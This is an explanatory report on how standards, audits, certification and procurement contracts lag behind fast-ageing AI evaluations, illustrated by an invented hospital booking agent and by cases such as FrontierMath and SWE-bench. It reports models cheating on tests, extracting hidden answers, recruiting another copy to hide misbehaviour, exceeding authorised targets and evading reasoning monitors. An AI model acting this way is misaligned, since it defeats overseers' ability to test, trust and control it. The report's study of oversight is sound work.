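# How audits, procurement rules and standards keep up with changing AI safety practices

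## How a safety practice becomes a requirement

AI safety requirements oblige the developers, sellers or users of an AI system to test, secure or document it in a specified way. They appear in laws, purchasing contracts, grant conditions and insurance policies. The people who write these documents usually take their test methods from work that began in a laboratory or research group. A standards body writes the method down, a law or contract refers to that text, an assessor checks whether a company meets it, and an accreditation body confirms that the assessor is competent. Buyers, funders, courts and insurers then rely on the result without having seen any of this work.

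AI test methods change within months, while standards, certificates and contracts often stay the same for years. A hospital or an insurer can therefore keep relying on a method that researchers have already dropped.

### The terms, on one invented case

Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task without a person prompting each step. The agent reads referral letters, finds a free scanner slot and books the patient in.

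Before the sale, the company's engineers give the agent 500 made-up letters and count how often it puts the right patient in the right slot. This is an *evaluation*, a test or study of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It produces a measurement but doesn't set a pass mark. One real example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a US government testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The questions concern chemistry that can be used for good or harm, so a model that scores 67% might be a useful assistant or a dangerous one. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, left that judgement to the government.

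A *standard* can supply the missing pass mark. It is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. For example, a standard for booking agents might require a test on at least 500 letters with at least 98% of bookings correct, and the engineers' figure would then pass or fail against that requirement.

Somebody still has to show that it passes, and any procedure for doing so is called a *conformity assessment*. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, sorts these procedures by who carries them out. If the company checks its own agent and signs a statement, the assessment is first-party and the statement is a declaration. If the hospital tests the agent on letters from its own wards, the assessment is second-party, because the hospital has a user's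 interest in the outcome. A firm that is independent of the company and has no user's interest in the agent makes a third-party assessment. An outside consultant hired to carry out an internal audit on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. The distinction matters in AI because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December 2026.

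In an *audit*, someone other than those responsible examines whether claims are true or requirements are met. (The ISO/IEC definition is wider and includes a company's internal audits.) The hospital's auditor may never run a letter through the agent. She might ask who chose the 500 letters, whether the engineers threw out awkward ones, and whether they tested the same version that the wards use. She works to requirements that somebody set before she arrived.

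If a third party is satisfied, it can issue a *certification*, a written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company could properly hold a certificate for it even while its agent booked patients into the wrong scanner. ISO/IEC also notes that the assurance a certificate conveys is not, of itself, a contractual or legal guarantee. If a patient misses a scan, the hospital has to rely on its contract or the general law.

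*Accreditation*, one level higher, is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent to do a stated kind of assessment. The accreditation body examines the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency, and does not need to examine the booking agent. The hospital therefore trusts the agent because it has a certificate, and trusts the certificate because the certifier is accredited. People at each step further from the agent know less about how it behaves.

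### Who does what

New methods for testing advanced AI come largely from the developers themselves and a few independent groups. One such group, METR, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access they provide. Another group, Apollo Research, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, and tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission in its charter, and that a separate team would build products for monitoring agents. Both groups publish evaluations and reviews but do not issue certificates with them. Their access also depends on developers' goodwill. Developers can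 limit what outside evaluators see or do without them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026).

A practice can spread widely from such a group without any standard requiring it. METR prototyped a scheme under which a developer ties its planned safeguards to measurements of what its models can do, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. METR's *Featured Research* includes an analysis of the elements that twelve of these policies share. However, each developer can rewrite its own policy. A more recent idea is at an earlier stage. On 29 September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests on a model's final version could not have caught incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators inside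 the developer with the same access as employees. The next day it published non-binding principles for their work.

Standards bodies turn practices into agreed texts. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) have run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Countries take part through national bodies, and each country has one vote, according to the committee's chair, Wael Diab. The committee's ISO page lists 59 standards and a joint working group with the health informatics committee. A standard for the hospital's agent might plausibly begin in that group.

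The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Their standards can gain a legal force that ISO's lack. The European Commission first sends them a request naming the legal requirements to cover. They draft the standard, and the Commission reviews it against the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. If satisfied, the Commission cites the text, called a *harmonised standard*, in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and the burden of proving otherwise falls on the authorities. This rule is called the *presumption of conformity*. An international standard on a related subject cannot replace a harmonised standard. The Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for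 a new standard.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, does much of the groundwork. It convenes a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, and one of the consortium's groups writes "zero drafts" of standards for AI testing. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes how these drafts go to private-sector standards bodies, which then take over the work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not made records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments public, so it is hard to judge how much the consortium has achieved.

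NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. But it has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which leaves standards committees and hospitals little able to use its test results.

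Accreditation bodies are mostly national. According to ISO/IEC, their authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation is the least developed step for AI. Certifiers are accredited for specific activities, so someone has to define an activity before an accreditor can recognise competence in it. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported in October 2026 that California has begun to set terms for AI auditors by law.

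### One change of method

The hospital's standard counts correct bookings. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, described the weakness of such tests to the Associated Press with the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the flight was booked correctly, so they missed serious mistakes the agent made along the way. The better method examines the entire sequence of steps. At the hospital, an agent that scored 98% might have opened other patients' records or cancelled someone else's scan to free the slot, and the final calendar entry would still look correct.

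Suppose researchers publish the better method in the same month that the hospital signs its contract. All the dates below are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Researchers publish the method. The hospital signs a four-year contract that names the standard's 2026 edition. |
| June 2029 | The standards body publishes a new edition, which requires the assessor to read the agent's full log. |
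| March 2030 | The certifier's staff have learned to read such logs, and the accreditation body recognises the certifier for the new edition. |
| January 2031 | The contract runs out. Its successor names the new edition and obliges the company to keep logs and hand them over. |
| May 2031 | The certifier issues the company's first certificate under the new edition. |

Nothing changes at the hospital when the new edition appears in June 2029. The company must still give it a certificate under the 2026 edition, and can earn one by counting bookings. Even if the hospital persuaded the company to amend the contract that summer, no certifier would be accredited for the new edition until the following March. An accredited certifier with trained staff would still have no logs to review unless the company had agreed to keep them.

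The *revision lag* is the time between the discovery of a better practice and the first application of a requirement that reflects it. In this example the lag is 52 months, and drafting takes up 29 of them. Faster drafting helps only if the later steps can also happen sooner. If the standards body had finished a year earlier, the hospital would have gained nothing, because the contract would still have run until January 2031.

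A standards body can cancel an edition of its own standard, but it has no power over the documents in which other people have copied or cited that edition. For example, the 2020 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary cancelled and replaced the 2004 edition, but in June 2026 the online glossary of ONAC, Colombia's accreditation body, still presented the 2004 definitions. A glossary is one of the least harmful places for outdated definitions, and this one is not evidence that ONAC assesses anyone by outdated rules.

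The links do not have to move in the order of the table. The hospital could have required the company to hand over full logs in its first contract, and had its own staff or a hired evaluator read them. That would be a second-party assessment, which needs no new standard or accredited certifier. The US government has taken a step in this direction with an agreement between NIST's centre and the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. The obstacle for an ordinary hospital is a lack of expertise. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Stevie Bergman of the NIST centre spoke of the need to equip adopters of AI systems to evaluate them for their own uses, and one of the centre's projects concerns the adoption of agents in healthcare. Even with that help, a company that sells to forty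 hospitals might face forty different tests, and no hospital could compare its results with another's. Standards and certificates exist largely to spare buyers this problem.

The shortest possible lag is therefore not the right goal either. Auditors need requirements that stay fixed long enough to audit against, and if the text changed every month, a certificate would mean something different each time. But the harm from leaving a text unchanged also grows. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment simply to satisfy a legal requirement. Such a company will count bookings for as long as that is enough to pass. Even with an accurate certificate and an honest auditor, the hospital will not learn whether the agent has been cancelling other people's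 scans. A requirement stays meaningful only while meeting it gives the buyer, funder, court or insurer the information they need. The task is to find ways of revising the text, the reference to it, the assessor's qualifications, the certificate and the contract that keep this true, without changing the rules so often that nobody can be held to them.

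## How AI tests go out of date and how long rules take to follow

How often a requirement needs revising depends on how long its test stays useful to buyers and auditors. Recent AI tests have failed because models reached the top of the scale, questions were faulty or had leaked, the scale was too short for the newest models, or the models' behaviour under test changed.

### Scores at the top of the scale

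FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems. Most came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed several weeks of research into one question. The best model scored about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

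Scores then rose quickly, nearing the maximum in 14 months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* put OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro at 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the later GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the model of that name. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that the test could no longer separate the strongest models.

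But the 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a corrected edition, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. With 19 of the original 50 problems faulty, a perfect mathematician might have scored only 62% if every fault caused a right answer to be marked wrong. Part of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to the later GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% may therefore come from the corrections. The final rise, from 83.0% to 97.6%, was measured on the corrected set.

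OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't suggest that this gave OpenAI's models an unfair advantage, since it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not.

Whether saturation matters depends on the purpose of the requirement. A hospital would be pleased if every booking agent on the market passed its test, and the test could still exclude a bad newcomer. In a test of dangerous abilities, a perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. With production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that these weaknesses might have been in the models' training data, so it built a second version from weaknesses of the previous three months.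 Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%, a much wider gap than the older test had shown.

A replacement can also be too hard. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September, before it declared Tier 4 saturated (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two. If a rule adopted this test now, the results would provide almost no information about weaker models, because they would all score near zero.

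### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Three engineers reviewed each task before publication. In each task, an AI model receives a description of a fault in a real software project and has to repair the code. Hidden tests then check the repair. AI companies routinely quoted their scores when they released models.

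On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, most often a hidden test that required details missing from the description. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set, so a skilled programmer could expect to score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

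The audit also found that answers had leaked. The tasks come from public code, which many developers use for training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of the original repairs. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so two large errors can offset each other and produce a believable score.

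OpenAI advised developers to use another coding test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers found 249 in the other. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, only 73% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Some tasks had checks lax enough to accept incomplete repairs. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for that reason.

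A buyer who followed OpenAI's advice in February would have based a requirement on a test that OpenAI disowned about five months later. OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But SWE-bench Verified is public, and anyone can check the examples in the February audit.

### A scale that is too short

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success against length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond them, and METR has little evidence for where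 it is.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". None of the suite's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). On 8 May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

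The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June show how unreliable they can be. The model often cheated, which in METR's usage means that it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden method. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
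| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge the model's abilities.

If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. An auditor could not settle the matter by repeating the test, because the suite has too few long tasks. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR times most of its tasks by hiring skilled people to attempt them, so each attempt at a 100-hour task would take about 100 hours of an expert's time.

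### Models that behave differently under test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves much the same during the test as in ordinary use. Monitoring a model's written reasoning similarly assumes that the text reveals what the model is doing. Either assumption can become less accurate even when the questions and scoring stay the same.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. It warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

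A good result is hard to interpret under these conditions. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as better alignment and may well be right, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model respects limits or has learned to recognise when it is being observed.

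In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The tests explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, so the result does not show that the model hides its reasoning in everyday work. OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and to its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed. An auditor who relies on written reasoning should nevertheless recheck the method for each new model, even if the standard that describes it has not changed.

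This also affects the hospital's better method, which examines the agent's full log. A list of the patient records the agent opened remains useful as long as separate software compiles it. The agent's explanation of why it opened them is weaker evidence.

### Six stages of delay

Once a test has failed, the revision lag determines how long people go on using it. This lag, from the discovery of a better practice to the first requirement that applies it, has six stages:

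| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The people responsible for the requirement learn of the better practice and accept that the text must change. |
| Drafting | A committee or agency writes the new text. |
| Adoption | Its members approve the text and publish it. |
| Legal reference | A law, regulator or contract cites the new edition. |
| Transition | Companies adapt, and may use either edition in the meantime. |
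| Retraining | Assessors learn the new method, and an accreditation body confirms their competence. |

The lag excludes the time a fault goes unnoticed. The faulty problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 were in use for ten months before Epoch announced the errors, and Epoch published the correction 32 days later. OpenAI expects such faults to become easier to find, because AI models can now help inspect test questions.

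Epoch could act this fast because it owns the test and didn't need a vote, a legal citation or an accredited assessor. A harmonised European standard has to pass through all six stages, so when the EU's AI standards are ready depends on much more than how fast the drafters work.

Some stages overlap, so their lengths don't simply add up. In the invented hospital case, a shorter contract would have brought in the new method at most ten months earlier, because the certifier was retraining until March 2030.

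### How long a test is useful while in force

A small model shows how these delays combine with the ageing of tests. It is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose a test stays informative for *M* months after a committee chooses it. The requirement takes effect *L* months after that choice, and a new test replaces the old one *R* months later. When the requirement takes effect, the test has *M − L* useful months left, or none if *L* is larger than *M*. Dividing the useful months by the time in force gives

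informative share = min(1, max(0, *M − L*) / *R*).

FrontierMath Tier 4 supplies a value for *M*, the 14 months between its launch and its saturation.

| Months until the test takes effect (*L*) | Months until its replacement (*R*) | Informative share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 33% |
| 3 | 24 | 46% |
| 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 3 | 12 | 92% |
| 18 | any | 0% |

With a six-month initial delay and a two-year revision cycle, the test is useful for eight months and then stays in force for another sixteen. Halving the revision cycle helps more than halving the initial delay. However, cutting one month from the initial delay adds about four percentage points to the share of time the test is useful, while cutting one month from the revision cycle adds between one and two. If the initial delay is 18 months, revising more often has no effect, because each new test is out of date before it applies.

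The result depends heavily on *M*, which nobody knows in advance. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months from publication to OpenAI's audit, which would give 50% in the first row of the table. The result would be zero for SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended for about five months, and for METR's enlarged suite, which lasted a little over three months before the warning about its upper range.

The model assumes that a test is useful until a certain day and useless afterwards, although a saturated test can still exclude weak products. It also assumes that every replacement is as good as the test before it, but SWE-bench Pro was a poor replacement. It omits the cost of each change to companies and assessors, and it gives a month of uninformative testing the same weight for a chess program as for a hospital agent. Finally, it treats *M* as independent of the committee's choice, but a test might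 age faster once contracts depend on it, because companies then have a reason to train for it.

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) model confidence in a decision as falling exponentially after the evidence is gathered, quickly for an agent in a changing market and slowly for a simple classifier in a stable setting. They conclude that re-certification should be timed by the measured rate of decay rather than the calendar, which is a reason not to give every product the same schedule, such as quarterly re-testing. They offer the exponential curve only as an illustration and note that real decay often comes in jumps. FrontierMath had both patterns. Scores rose over many months, while the discovery of faulty problems cast doubt on all the earlier scores at once.

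### What ages more slowly

These cases all concern difficult tests for the most advanced models, where change is fastest, so they do not show that every safety practice lasts only a year or so. Separation of duties, incident reporting and access control have lasted much longer, and none of them depends on a difficulty level that a stronger model can exceed.

Separation of duties means that whoever produces a piece of evidence does not also approve it. Srivastava and Sah give the example of financial audit, where different people produce the evidence, verify it and decide what follows from it. These duties are separated because people are poor judges of their own work, and a more capable AI system does not change that.

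Incident reporting cannot saturate, because a system that causes more trouble generates more reports. It was also useful when METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR counted OpenAI's internal monitoring and its willingness to share incidents among the reassuring signs about the company's safety practices.

Access control limits who or what can open a file or use a system. AI test makers rely on it. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and OpenAI recommended password protection for test sets posted online, following its February audit.

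The details of these practices still need revision. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one of METR's tasks. The principle that a candidate should not see the answers still holds, but METR's barrier was too weak for a model that searches for ways around it. Similarly, a second copy of a model may not count as a separate reviewer if the first copy can try to enlist it in a cover-up. An incident form written before anyone knew of such behaviour might have no place to record it.

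The older practices can't replace tests either. People file incident reports only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Access limits can keep the booking agent out of patients' test results, but they can't be used to check whether it books the right patient. A four-year contract could reasonably fix the duties to keep logs, report wrong bookings and restrict the agent to the scheduling system. If it also fixed the 500-letter test for four years, the hospital could spend much of that time paying for results that were no longer informative.

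## What a requirement fixes: an outcome, a process or a test

A duty to keep logs goes out of date more slowly than a test on 500 letters because the two clauses regulate different things. An *outcome requirement* states what the system must or must not do, such as that the booking agent must not cancel another patient's scan. A *process requirement* states what the organisation must do, such as working out how the agent might cancel a scan, reducing that risk and keeping records of the work. A *test requirement* specifies a procedure and usually a score, such as 98% correct on 500 made-up letters.

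The same number can appear in more than one kind of requirement. If the contract requires 98% of real bookings on the wards to be correct, the number is an outcome, and the hospital can check it only once the agent is in use. If the 98% applies to the made-up letters, it is a test score, which the company can reach before the sale. A company can also meet one requirement while breaching another. An agent might pass the test and cancel someone's scan the next day. The test result would still stand, and the company might still have a record of sound risk management.

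### What published requirements contain

Aviation has long used outcome requirements. Aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out. The EU's AI Act also contains an outcome requirement, but it sets no numerical target. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the Act leaves others to decide what is appropriate for a particular product.

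ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and decide what to do about those risks. The organisation must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes, and use internal audits and management reviews to check whether staff do all this. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. The control on testing requires it to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems, and by what criteria. The standard does not specify a test set or a score, so a certifier checks whether the organisation has a testing plan and follows it.

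EN 18286, the quality management standard that the European Commission requested for the AI Act, also regulates process. BSI, the British standards body, announced the British edition on 23 July 2026 in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

NIST AI 800-2 describes how to test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software gives to a model and then grades. NIST's testing centre released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Under the draft, evaluators first decide what they want to measure and choose a benchmark that measures it. They then design a protocol, run it and look for bugs. Finally, they estimate the uncertainty, share the details and qualify their claims.

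Some of the practices are specific. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article on the draft, describes a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The limit prevents one agent from beating another by using far more computing power. Test authors can also plant unique strings of characters in their files to help evaluators check later whether a model saw the questions during training.

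Even so, AI 800-2 has no pass mark and lets evaluators choose the benchmark, so it is closer to a voluntary process requirement for evaluators than to a test a product can pass. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, asked NIST to address evaluation for certification because certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly use evaluation results.

The document also seems to have remained a draft. In July 2026 a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU built its own guidance on AI 800-2 and still cited the January text, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. On 24 November it released another first draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until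 February. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

BSI is a standards body that also sells several kinds of assessment. It was already certifying organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 when it launched three more schemes on 14 October 2026, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

| BSI service | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
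|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification (existing) | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certificate for the organisation |
| AI risk management (new) | How well a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust |
| Performance of language-model applications (new) | The application's output, including correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity | A report on results, strengths and areas for improvement |
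| High-risk biometric systems (new, pilot) | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | Help in preparing for the formal assessment, until BSI gains the legal status to carry it out |

A buyer could easily misread two of these services. The risk management certificate names a product, but it covers how the developer handles that product's risks, not how the product behaves. The performance test does measure behaviour, but it is not what BSI's accreditation covers. BSI's web page for the test, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, lists accreditation from three national bodies, which applies to BSI's ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

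### The argument for leaving tests to assessors

One view is that rules meant to last should fix outcomes or processes and leave the choice of tests to assessors. The argument has four premises, of which the last is easy to leave unstated:

1. Tests go out of date sooner than outcomes and processes do.
2. Formal revision is too slow to replace each test in time.
3. Competent assessors can choose current tests themselves.
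4. Conformity with the lasting text, together with the tests that assessors choose, gives buyers the information they need.

Tests go out of date quickly, as FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified did within a year and a half. A test written into a standard would probably go out of date sooner, because standards are published. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the particular questions rather than the skill. Scale therefore kept the DualChem questions out of circulation, which would be impossible if a standard had to print them.

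Process requirements seem to last longer. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent under training or test undermines its operators' controls. The agencies could draw on an existing NIST guide to cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but they had to add steps for agents, such as confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Process requirements also last partly because they are vague. A bare instruction to assess risks can hardly go out of date, but it gives an auditor little to hold a company to. The same is true of the phrase "state of the art" in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

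AI 800-2 supports the claim that revision is slow. NIST can finish the document without a committee vote. Yet researchers at Princeton University asked NIST in March to add reliability tests, and eight months later there was apparently still no final text. This is a reason to keep tests out of any text that takes years to change, though they could still go in a separate text with a faster procedure.

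The premise about assessors is weaker. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing any task, and each attempt is independent. An assessor who runs every task once will report a score of about 70%. If she runs each task five times and counts only tasks that succeed every time, the score is 17%. If she counts tasks that succeed at least once in five attempts, it is 99.8%. All three scores describe the same agent accurately, but if each appeared alone on a separate certificate, a buyer would conclude that the certificates covered very different products.

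The Princeton researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and found that the same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. Consistency still matters to the hospital. If an agent always fails on the same kind of letter, staff can handle those letters themselves, but they can't do this if it fails on different letters every day.

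Identical procedures would not solve the whole problem, because a prompt that suits one model may not bring out the abilities of another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

Letting assessors choose their tests also lets them choose easy ones. A company that pays for its own assessment would prefer the assessor who accepts one success in five. Assessors may also be lenient without meaning to. The network warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour what a machine can score, and it expects many outside evaluators to be short of money. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

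Assessors still lack agreed methods for some of this work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among AI security priorities. They ranked specifications for high-end red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such services, so the paper is better evidence that the specifications are missing than of how urgently they are needed.

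Rules can limit these problems without naming a test. They can require assessors to publish the number of runs, the scoring rule and the reasons for their choice, which would at least explain the gap between 17% and 99.8%. Qualification rules, such as those in ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, can exclude assessors who lack the necessary skills. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes standards under which laboratories show that the measured property stays within stated limits across repeated tests, rather than that the outputs are identical. Laboratories would also report how much the property varied across runs and hardware.

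Shared tests are another remedy. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that runs models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. It began with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet help anyone choose a booking agent. VDE, a German technology organisation, describes MISSION KI, a quality standard with uniform criteria so that public buyers can compare AI products.

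NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to design evaluations around their own objectives, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. The two projects serve different needs. A hospital comparing a dozen agents needs a common test, but once it has chosen an agent, it needs to know how that agent handles its own doctors' letters.

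### Two firms with the same certificate

A hard case is the easiest way to judge the unstated premise that conformity gives buyers the information they need. Suppose two firms sell AI agents that book scans, and both hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The agents use tools, which are software functions that let them open patient records and change the scanner calendar. The first firm tests its agent with the tools switched off, describing situations in writing and grading the agent's replies. The second firm gives its agent a copy of the scheduling system and examines what it does there.

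Only the second firm can find out whether its agent cancels other people's scans. An agent may write that it would never do this, then do it while looking for a free slot. Some evidence suggests that tools can change the results of safety tests. CLS Labs' *NIST AI RMF Playbook Contribution* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often against 47 of 101 models when tools were available, but nobody appears to have reviewed the figures independently.

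Testing is also harder when an agent has tools. NIST warns that agents can use their tools to cheat on an evaluation, and it built software to search its own past test records for cheating. The second firm therefore has to read its agent's logs before it can trust a good score.

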